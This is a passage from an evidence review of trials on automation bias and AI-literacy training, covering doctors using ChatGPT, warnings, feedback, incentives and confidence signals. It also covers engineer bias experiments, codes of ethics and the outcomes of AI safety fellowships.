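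The average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the advice to the second group was sound. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the planted errors could hardly have misled the rest.

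The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and the researchers randomized only who received the errors. The result suggests that 20 hours of training did not remove automation bias, but without the training, the doctors might have lost 14 points, or 30. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to assign it at random as well, giving four groups: trained and untrained doctors, each with sound or flawed advice. The course would have worked if the flawed advice did less damage to the trained doctors.

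There is some reason to think untrained doctors would do worse. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment in which clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar". But the experimenters did not randomly assign familiarity, and following a recommendation is a mistake only when it is wrong.

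### What the AI was worth to trained doctors

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a companion trial, also in Pakistan, which tested whether AI helps doctors who have been trained to use it. Of the 58 doctors who completed it, those with GPT-4o and conventional resources averaged 71.4%, and those with conventional resources alone averaged 42.6%. The two groups took about the same time per case.

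Again, every doctor had AI training, so the difference measures the value of GPT-4o to doctors with that training. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least ten hours, and LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers ran the trial, says the doctors completed 20. Because the trial had no untrained group for comparison, it can't support the published abstract's conclusion that the results underscore a "critical need for AI education", though that conclusion may be true.

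Comparing the trial of Pakistani doctors with an earlier one provides weak evidence for training. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the earlier trial, published in 2024, which randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The Pakistani doctors may have gained more because they had learned how to use AI, but they also had far more room to improve, since they scored about 43% without it. The trials also differed in their doctors and dates, and any of these differences could have produced the contrast.

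The companion trial also complicates the result about planted errors. GPT-4o raised trained doctors' scores by 27.5 points after adjustment. Suppose that the doctors in the other trial had recognised every planted error and ignored it. They would still have lost the help of good advice on three cases out of six. If that help was worth 27.5 points per case, losing it on half of the cases would lower the average by:

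0.5 × 27.5 ≈ 14 points

This nearly equals the drop that the researchers attribute to automation bias. The match is partly luck, because the doctors in the two trials scored quite differently. But it means at least some of the 14 points may come from missing good advice rather than following bad advice. A group with no AI would have helped to separate the two effects. If doctors with flawed advice did worse on the affected cases than doctors with no advice, the errors must have misled them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

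Under-reliance was a danger for these doctors too. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could consult it, so on average they would have done better by copying its answers. A course that made them more suspicious of all its answers could have lowered their scores further. Yet LUMS reports that doctors did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which tended to involve warning signs or circumstances that the AI had missed. A good course would help doctors recognise those cases in advance, rather than teach them to trust the AI more or less in general.

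### Why some lessons seem to work

Four of these experiments allow at least a rough comparison between situations where people should have doubted the AI and situations where they could have trusted it:

| Experiment | What people did in the lesson | Where the AI deserved doubt | Where the AI deserved more trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Read a text | Accepted 7 points fewer wrong answers (may be chance) | Rejected 18 points more right answers |
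| Fan and colleagues | Played through a model's training | Gave in less often to a malicious chatbot | Also gave in less often to a charity's chatbot |
| Clerc and colleagues | Practised judging and revising | Accepted 15 points fewer weak prompts | Rejected 5 points more good prompts (may be chance) |
| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | Watched and read about prompting | Chose the right brand 11 points less often (may be chance) | Produced slightly better work |

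The interactive lessons changed behaviour in the intended direction, while the Estonian text and the consultants' materials did not. These results suggest that practice works better than reading, but the lessons also differed in length, subject and audience, and Morrill and Noetel's text worked without any practice. A proper test would teach the same content for the same length of time through reading and through practice. A course can also combine the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations before an exercise with a chatbot.

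The content of a lesson may matter as much as its form. The consultants learned how to get more out of GPT-4, and they seem to have relied on it more. The Estonian students read about its failings, and they rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. The French pupils practised judging whether individual prompts and answers were good enough, and they became somewhat more selective. In each case people did roughly what the lesson had encouraged. An employer who wants staff to tell right answers from wrong ones should therefore have them practise on a mixture of both, preferably including the kinds of mistakes that occur in their own work.

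People's ratings of their own AI literacy are a poor guide to how well they judge AI output. Among the French pupils, there was almost no correlation (0.01) between self-reported views of AI and final scores. The Estonian students felt better informed after a lesson that seems to have made their choices worse. A course could therefore raise scores on the confidence scales common in Woods and colleagues' review while making its graduates more likely to miss an error or reject good advice.

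Counting only over-reliance would have hidden the problem in the Estonian trial, as it would have with the clerk's course on hallucinations. Puppart and Aru would have found a small improvement and could reasonably have called for a larger trial of the same text. But participants also rejected more right answers, so the text needs changing before that.

A change in behaviour right after a lesson may also fade. The Estonian students, the American adults and the consultants all took their test in the same session as the lesson, and the French pupils took theirs two days later. None of them had to keep checking the AI for weeks while it was usually right, which is when the clerk with 80 claims a day would be most tempted to stop.

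## Trials that change feedback, incentives or the tool instead

Instead of training staff to catch more AI mistakes, an employer could put a warning on the screen, tell staff which of their decisions turned out wrong, pay them for accuracy, or buy a tool that flags its own doubtful answers. Recent trials have tested all four, and some of the effects look larger than those of training.

### Telling people to be sceptical

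A warning is the easiest option, and many chatbots already carry one. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger version in four experiments with 131 people, who sorted either geometric shapes or real and AI-generated pictures. A supposed AI gave them advice that was right about 90% of the time, except in a middle phase when its accuracy fell in steps to 45%. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told a randomly chosen group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

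The extra instruction made almost no difference. People who received it accepted 44.2% of the wrong advice, compared with 46.0% for the others, and benefited slightly less from the right advice. Peters says in a statement from TRR 318, the research centre behind the study, that the findings matter for the disclaimers on chatbots such as ChatGPT. However, the comparison group also knew that the AI made mistakes, so the experiments compared a strong warning with a mild one.

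A specific warning about the AI's error rate reduced errors compared with no warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to play clinicians and classify tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. The AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. Students told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 29% for students told nothing about its accuracy. A third group, told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, misclassified 20%, but the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance. The warning did not noticeably worsen performance on samples where the AI was right.

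The task probably helps to explain this success, because anyone who doubted the AI could see which colour predominated in the sample, whereas the shapes and pictures were much harder to judge. The uninformed students followed wrong advice most often, even though they later estimated the AI's error rate more accurately than the others, so knowing the error rate was not enough by itself. In a later experiment by Vicente and Matute, even people who were warned made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without it.

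### Telling people whether the answer was right

Feedback gives people evidence about the specific tool they are using. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people use this evidence. In the largest, 420 students answered 30 questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, then reconsidered five of them with advice from an AI. Some students discussed each question with the AI, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, while others saw only its answer in one line.

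On the first four questions, the AI was either always right or always wrong, and about half of the students saw the correct answer after each one. On the fifth, the AI always recommended the wrong answer to a question that the student had originally answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

| Switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
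|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line answer, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line answer, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students did not trust an AI that had always been right significantly more than one that had always been wrong. With feedback, they could tell the two apart, but the AI could also mislead them more easily when it had been right so far. After the AI had answered correctly four times in conversation, 67% of students who had received feedback confirming this gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size.

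This is a problem for any tool that is usually right. If a tool gets 90% of its answers right, four in a row will be right about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A benefits clerk who got feedback on four summaries would usually learn that the tool is reliable and have less reason to check the fifth.

Feedback also helped less when people were unsure of the subject. An earlier experiment with 123 students ended with a question they had answered with little confidence. Even after feedback had shown that the AI was wrong four times out of four, 61% switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

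Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback may be rare outside the laboratory. The clerk might learn of a wrongly refused claim months later, after an appeal, or never. An office could provide feedback itself by adding a few summaries with known errors to the day's 80 and telling the clerk right afterwards which ones they were. The clerk would also see more failures than the tool produces on its own.

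The one-line answers misled far fewer students overall than the conversations did (17% against 42%). But the AI's arguments evidently also helped people recognise good advice, so removing them would remove much of the benefit of having an AI. On the first four questions, among students who disagreed with the AI and got no feedback, conversation persuaded 81% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line answers persuaded 25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong.

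### Money and time pressure

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They studied it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer to others.

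The first experiment had 359 participants. Those who had the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were about 12 points more confident than people without the chatbot, although it was wrong about half the time.

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People without AI solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% when the chatbot was set to be wrong is a better measure of the damage, and it is still large. When the chatbot was set to be right, people solved 71.0%.

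The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit (72.3% against 74.6%). But their accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9% on puzzles with the chatbot available, and by a similar amount on a puzzle without it. The time limit seems to have made people worse at the puzzles in general, but not more trusting of AI. Some of the drop occurred because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

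In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed 92.2% of the right advice, compared with 87.6%. Unlike the lesson for Estonian students, payment and feedback together reduced both kinds of mistake.

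| Share of puzzles solved | Control group | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot unavailable | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Over-reliance remained a serious problem even with payment and feedback. People solved far fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. They solved 63.3% of all the puzzles where it was available, which on average was no better than working without it.

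Everyone in the treatment group received both payment and feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them worked. The group also did much better without the chatbot, which suggests that much of the gain came from working harder on the puzzles rather than from judging AI better. If so, an employer who copied the scheme would also have to give staff time for the extra work.

### A traffic light on each recommendation

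A tool can also direct people's effort to the answers that most need checking. Qazi and colleagues tested this with 72 doctors, who each diagnosed six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a red, orange or green light for each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others for their diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

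According to the trial's registration, by Qazi and colleagues, the colour of the light would depend on the average of three AI models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. Red meant an average below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange an average above that level but under 100%, and green a rating of 100% from all three models. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also produced the recommendation, so only the ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would come from other models.

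Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Confidence ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% average 75%, so the doctor sees a red light. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 65% average about 83%, so the light is orange despite the one low rating. If all three models mistake a rare disease for a common one, the light is also orange when their ratings are all 95%, and green when they are all 100%. The system can detect disagreement and low confidence, but not an error that all three models make with high confidence. A green light on such an error could be worse than no light, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop checking.

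The errors in the trial were probably easier for the lights to flag than those in a hospital would be. The researchers planted them, and a model may more easily spot a mistake that someone else inserted than one it would have made itself. A fairer test would use wrong recommendations that ChatGPT had produced on its own, including some that fooled all three models.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it doesn't show whether the doctors rejected more bad advice, made better use of good advice, or both. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would average about 15 points per case. In the earlier trial of AI-trained doctors, planted errors lowered the average score by 14 points. The 7.6-point gain is about half of that, but the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, so we can't conclude that the lights would recover half the loss. The confidence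 interval also includes a gain of little more than one point.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another option is to make people commit to an answer before the AI shows its own. Interviewed for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw recommends that people form their own answer first when skills or critical thinking matter, then use AI to challenge it. This is sensible advice, but Shaw and Nave's experiments did not test it.

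Two of the studies above show that deciding first is not enough to protect people from wrong advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, all the students answered every question before receiving any advice and were instructed to think critically in the conversations, but many still gave up correct answers. Peters and Scharlau's participants sorted all the images without advice at least a day before the AI session, but still accepted about 45% of the wrong advice. Neither study can show how much worse people would have done without deciding first, because everyone in both studies did so.

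Deciding first probably helps most when people know the subject. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI talked an estimated 82% of people out of a correct answer when they were 50% confident in it, compared with 60% when they were 90% confident. Deciding first should also help when people can settle a disagreement by looking something up, which the students could not do. A clerk who has noted "13 March" and then sees "3 March" in the summary only has to look at the letter again. But noting the date first means reading the letter, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. An office might therefore require this step only where a mistake would cost someone an allowance.

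### Comparison with teaching

Few studies have tested a lesson against feedback or a redesigned tool in the same experiment. None of the trials described here or among the lessons did so. The nearest substitute is to compare trials that recorded both how much wrong advice people accepted and how much right advice they rejected:

| What people received | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
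|---|---|---|
| Four-minute text about ChatGPT | 55.9% → 48.7% (may be chance) | 19.1% → 36.8% |
| Instruction to be sceptical | 46.0% → 44.2% | 14.1% → 14.9% |
| Notice that 20% of the advice is wrong | 29% → 13% | Little change |
| Payment and immediate feedback | 80.0% → 57.7% | 12.4% → 7.8% |

The first figure in each pair is for people who did not receive the measure. Payment and feedback had the best results overall, but the tasks differed greatly, and the figures in the last row cover only people who chose to open the chatbot. Payment and feedback continued throughout the test, while the Estonian students finished their lesson before the test began. The results justify testing feedback against a good course, but they don't show that feedback would work better. The French workshop and the doctors' courses produced no comparable figures.

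Feedback can be seen as a form of training, since the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues applied what they had learned from four questions to a fifth. But they had learned about one particular AI. If the clerk's office replaced its summary tool, knowledge of the old tool would be out of date, while a clerk who had learned how to check a summary could use that skill on the new one. Researchers could distinguish knowledge of one AI from a transferable skill by withdrawing the feedback, changing the AI and measuring reliance again a month later.

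The effect of signals may also depend on training. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues required every doctor to have had at least ten hours of instruction on language models, including practice in evaluating their output. A red light prompts a doctor to look again but doesn't show what to look for, so it might do little for someone without that practice. It could equally do more for untrained doctors, who may have fewer doubts of their own. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign the lights to half of the trained doctors and half of the untrained ones.

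*Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) recommends both interfaces that flag uncertainty and training that helps people recognise when they are deferring too much. Shaw and Nave's experiments tested neither, and Wharton has a financial interest in recommending training because it sells courses to managers. Combining the two is still reasonable if the tool flags doubtful answers and the training teaches people how to check them.

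## Training the people who build AI: experiments, courses and fellowships

Training engineers could do far more good per person than training the people who use AI tools. An engineer who fixes a tool that summarizes claimants' letters protects everyone whose letters go through it, while a clerk who learns to check the summaries protects only the claimants whose letters that clerk handles. One large experiment measured the errors in systems engineers had built. The courses and fellowships that prepare people for AI safety work mostly report what happened to their graduates' careers.

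### Four hundred engineers and a maths test

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that an employer might use to screen job applicants, predicting their maths ability from the biographical details on their applications. The engineers trained their algorithms on data from an international survey of adult skills, then applied them to 20,000 other people. The researchers had these people's scores on a standardised maths test, so they could check every prediction. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

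About 80% of the engineers were students on a university machine-learning course, and the rest were freelancers. Many of the students were hardly beginners, since 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four groups:

| Group | Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Biased sample | None |
| Better data | Representative sample | None |
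| Reminder | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Biased sample | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative samples |

The trial's registration, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), describes the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. An algorithm trained on it could learn to underrate women. One standard correction gives more weight to people the sample under-represents.

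According to the registration, students' grades and freelancers' bonuses depended on how accurate their predictions were for a representative group that included women. The researchers also randomly varied the pass mark and the extra credit for students. All the engineers therefore had a personal reason to correct the bias, which they might not have at a company that tests its product on the same skewed data used to train it.

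Representative data did the most to reduce bias. Engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to the incentives, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit. An extra hour of work presumably achieves more when the data are representative.

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance (how much the predictions scatter) and not bias (how far they are off on average). Suppose a woman's true score is 270, and five engineers' algorithms predict 230, 240, 250, 260 and 270. The average is 250, so they underrate her by 20 points. Five engineers who received the reminder predict 246, 248, 250, 252 and 254, which also average 250. A common measure of error, the mean squared error, is the square of the bias plus the variance:

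Without the reminder: 20² + 200 = 600

With the reminder: 20² + 8 = 408

The error has fallen by about a third, but the algorithms underrate the woman by as much as before. An employer that looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had dealt with the bias.

Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. The experiment randomised who received the guidance, not who understood it. Those who understood it may simply have been better programmers, so teaching it more thoroughly might not bring the others up to their level. The registration listed the risk that programmers would misunderstand the techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly. A course with exercises and feedback could reduce misunderstanding and incorrect use, but the experiment tested only a paper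 to read.

Cowgill and colleagues also gave the engineers a test of implicit bias about gender and careers. Engineers who showed less bias did not write less biased code, and neither did women or members of minorities. This is a correlation, but it gives employers little reason to expect that changing engineers' attitudes will fix their algorithms. A mixed team could still help, because two men's prediction errors tended to be similar, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions cancelled out more of the error than averaging two men's.

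The experiment measured behaviour better than most studies of training do, but it covered only one assignment, in 2019, when engineers still wrote most of their code themselves. It concerned unfair predictions, and a reminder may not work the same way for hazards such as loss of control, where engineers have no test scores to check their work against. None of the later studies below repeats the design, though several suggest why engineers ignore guidance.

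### Codes of ethics

Professional bodies often try to influence engineers through codes of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) adopted one in 1972 and updated it in 2018. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

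Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer, then chose between two actions in each of 11 scenarios. About half, selected at random, read a short version of the code and could open the full one. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario. One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen's software hid its cars' pollution from inspectors. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code would have written such software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

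The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment compared a detailed appeal to ethics with a vague one. Peters and Scharlau's experiments on warnings about AI advice had the same limitation. With only about 50 professionals in each group, McNamara and colleagues would probably have missed even a 20-point difference in a single scenario. In some scenarios, the code had little to improve. For example, only one of the 63 students would have taken company data home on a personal hard drive.

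McNamara and colleagues modelled their experiment on Cleek and Leonard's experiment with business students, which also found no effect. But McNamara and colleagues cite several other studies outside computing in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review, concludes that ethical guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. That may well be true of software developers, but the evidence from other professions is more mixed.

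The most interesting result came from a comparison that was not randomised. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate after the scenarios had been willing to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting developers' decisions to well-known cases may influence them more than a code of ethics does. This seems plausible, since a student who knows that Volkswagen paid some $30 billion has a reason to refuse that a list of principles does not give. But students who follow such news may also be more conscientious. An experiment could test this by describing the scandal to a random half of participants before they decide. In a statement from NC State (2018), where the researchers worked, Murphy-Hill called a robust code of ethics admirable but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

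More practical guidance is evidently not enough if engineers lack the skill or patience to apply it. A common explanation for the weakness of codes is that they don't tell engineers what to do. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, makes this point and warns that companies can use ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything. The 2022 review describes a study whose participants sometimes had ethical concerns about their products but no clear way to address them. However, the engineers in the guidance group of Cowgill and colleagues' experiment had techniques specific to the problem they were working on, and most still did not use them.

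Engineers may also lack authority over some ethical questions. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that whether to build a product at all, for example, is not for the engineer to decide. The paper argues that engineers should deliberate about ethics during development instead of relying on a code of conduct. That could help with decisions they control, such as what data to collect, but they may have no power to change others, such as the release date.

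### Noticing a problem in the data

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, studied whether datasheets help machine-learning engineers notice ethical issues in data. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and explains who collected it, how, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd asked engineers to think aloud while they examined unfamiliar data for a face recognition system. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those who did not.

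Boyd divides what she calls ethical sensitivity into recognising an issue, working out its details and deciding what to do. For example, an engineer might notice that a collection of faces looks unbalanced, check where the photographs came from, then decide whether to collect more or abandon the dataset. The engineers relied heavily on the datasheets in the second step as well. The study is good evidence that datasheets help engineers notice and understand problems, but not that they lead to fairer systems. Thinking aloud may also make people more reflective than they would be in their ordinary work.

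Unlike a course, a datasheet reaches engineers when they are about to use the data. It also describes the particular dataset, whereas the reminder in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment was general. But a datasheet can only help if someone writes it and engineers open it. An employer could cheaply test whether datasheets help by adding them to a random half of its datasets and counting how many problems engineers report and fix in each half.

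Ethics lessons in computer science can also have students correct bias themselves. *How Might Data Science Students Consider Ethics?* (Vincent and Green, 2018) describes a pilot in a machine-learning class of more than 70 students at Santa Clara University in California. About half of them, in eight groups, chose to work on data about mortgages, small-business loans or criminal reoffending. Three groups found that the business-loan data contained too little about the borrowers to examine bias, so they did an ordinary project instead. The other five used software that measures and reduces discrimination in predictions. Some reduced it with little loss of accuracy, and the groups working on mortgages found a way to reduce discrimination and improve accuracy.

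Their professor, Sanjiv Das, judged these projects to be among the better ones in the class. That may reflect the students more than the lesson, because they had volunteered for the topic and the pilot had no control group. The organisers had also warned them that the data might contain ethical problems, so the exercise tested whether students could measure and correct a bias, not whether they would look for one unprompted.

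| Study | What participants received | What the researchers recorded | Outcome level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill and colleagues | A reminder, with or without guidance | Errors in the algorithms they wrote | Behaviour, in a set task |
| McNamara and colleagues | A code of ethics | Choices in fictional scenarios | Stated intentions |
| Boyd | A datasheet | Issues they noticed while thinking aloud | Applied knowledge |
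| Vincent and Green | A class project on bias | Projects and students' reactions | Satisfaction and applied knowledge |

### What the safety programmes report

Courses and fellowships in AI safety aim instead to bring more people into the field. Three of the best known differ greatly in size and intensity. MATS is a 12-week fellowship in which researchers work with mentors from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. ARENA runs a five-week technical course in London. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses of 25 to 40 hours.

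| Programme | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 446 fellows over four years | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field |
| BlueDot Impact | More than 10,000 alumni | 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 who finished, from 571 applicants | Six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up |

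The ARENA figure is the easiest to interpret because the course's report gives the details. All six people had confirmed their jobs before the course began, so the course can't have got them those jobs. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them for openings that came directly from their time at ARENA. Eight of the 26 participants had arrived from AI safety jobs or fellowships. They could raise a count of alumni working in the field a year later without having changed career direction.

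ARENA also reports large gains in self-rated skill. On a ten-point scale, participants' average confidence rose from 3.7 to 7.3 in testing language models and from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards). They estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. They very probably learned something from five weeks of full-time coding, but self-ratings can mislead. The Estonian students in Puppart and Aru's trial felt better informed after a lesson that seems to have worsened their choices. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, and giving participants a comparable test at the end would provide much better evidence.

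BlueDot Impact's figures are hard to reconcile. A quarter of 10,000 graduates would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot Impact's Dewi Erwan estimated in October 2026 that only two to three thousand people work full time on making AI go well. The organisation's alumni would then make up almost the entire field, yet its *Technical AI Safety* page mentions only "100s" of such alumni. The 25% may describe only recent courses, or "impactful roles" may include many jobs outside AI safety. Either would be reasonable to measure, but a prospective student or donor can't tell which it is.

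The cost per trainee is also unclear. MATS offers each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing, a total of $27,000 before housing, meals and staff. BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million, but that total is not a measure of what its courses cost per student, because it has also awarded $12.6 million in grants and plans to more than double its staff.

These problems are widespread. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* audited 17 programmes, including these three. Only two published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one published a full cost per outcome. None published any comparison group. Each programme either asked participants what difference it had made or did not address the question.

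### What graduates would have done anyway

People apply to AI safety fellowships because they want to work on AI safety, and the fellowships accept those who seem most likely to succeed, so many fellows would have found such work without the program. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% mentioned it with one. Fellows could choose more than one answer, so between 24% and 37% might have done alignment research anyway. Thomas-Walters adds that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests strong determination.

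MATS's more recent figures probably exaggerate its success. They are based on 123 survey replies from 2025, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. It treats the results as an upper bound on its impact. The breakdown by cohort also needs checking. It lists 94% of one cohort's 18 respondents at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI laboratories, which is possible only if the two categories overlap almost completely.

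Alumni's explanations of how MATS helped are more informative. Increased skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger CV, professional connections and mentors' references together had 75. A better CV can help someone get a job without improving their research. If a MATS graduate is chosen over an equally good researcher for the same post, MATS can report another placement even though the number of AI safety researchers hasn't increased.

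Thomas-Walters therefore argues that a placement adds to the field only if the graduate would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone equally good. The second condition depends on which people the field is short of. BlueDot Impact's Erwan considers talent the bottleneck, while a review by Weronika Żurek, which Thomas-Walters cites, finds a shortage of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. Erwan thinks about that many people work in the whole field, so junior researchers seem unlikely to be its main shortage.

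Some graduates go on to make AI systems more powerful. In 2024, MATS listed three alumni under work on AI capabilities, two of whom described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. This could be an undercount if alumni who have left safety work are less inclined to answer a safety programme's survey. Safety and capabilities work can also be hard to separate, since one of the three described the job as "alignment and pretraining". ARENA concedes that the skills it teaches apply to both kinds of work, so it selects people who seem likely to choose safety. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the fellowship scores how closely applicants' ranking of AI risks matches a reference ranking. Neither method can show how an applicant will respond if a company offers a much higher salary two years later.

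The most thorough attempt to estimate a programme's effect is *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research. The camp is a smaller programme outside the three, in which teams work on research projects. Holton and Yagudin traced the careers of 101 participants before and after the camp and judged which of those who did more safety research afterwards would have succeeded without it. They estimated that the camp turned 5–10% of participants into new safety researchers. If it did so for none of the people who ignored their survey, the figure would be 1.6% (4 out of 249).

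At the organisers' proposed budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, a camp that turned 5–10% of its 100 participants into researchers would cost $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher. That would be good value if the estimate is right, but the estimate depends on the assessors' opinions about what participants would otherwise have done. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, which they disclosed. To their credit, the organisers still published a figure as low as 1.6%.

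### Applicants just above and below the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity design, which compares applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. Someone who scores 80 when the pass mark is 80 is probably about as able and determined as someone who scores 79, so if their careers later diverge, the programme is the most likely reason. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities (2024)* used this design to study applicants to all 35 public universities in Texas. The typical student who was barely admitted was 12 percentage points more likely to get a bachelor's degree than one who was barely rejected, and eventually earned 8% more.

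Suppose that 18 months after a fellowship's decision, 70% of the people just above the line work in AI safety, as do 55% of those just below it. The effect of being admitted is then 15 points, not 70. Some rejected applicants also get in later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If 95% of the people above the line eventually take part and 20% of those below it do, the effect of taking part is:

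(70 − 55) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20) = 20 percentage points

This would considerably change the cost of a placement. If 80% of fellows end up in AI safety, $27,000 per fellow is about $34,000 for each one in the field. If the fellowship is responsible for only 20 of those 80 percentage points, it costs $135,000 for each person who would not otherwise be there. Funders should know which figure they are paying, though even the higher one could be good value for an excellent researcher.

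The comparison works only if applicants ranked close together are similar, and MATS's own data suggest they are. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, so the data can't show how badly the weakest applicants would have done, but that matters little for a comparison near the admission cutoff.

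Choosing the right cut-off is harder. In summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS. On its main research track, roughly the top 600 by score could apply to individual mentors, and about 120 people received offers in all. Comparing applicants just above and just below 600th place would not measure the fellowship's effect, because almost none of those just above it made it onto a mentor's list, so most people in both groups went without a fellowship. A better comparison would be between the last people to whom each mentor made an offer and the first on the waiting list, which had about 63 names.

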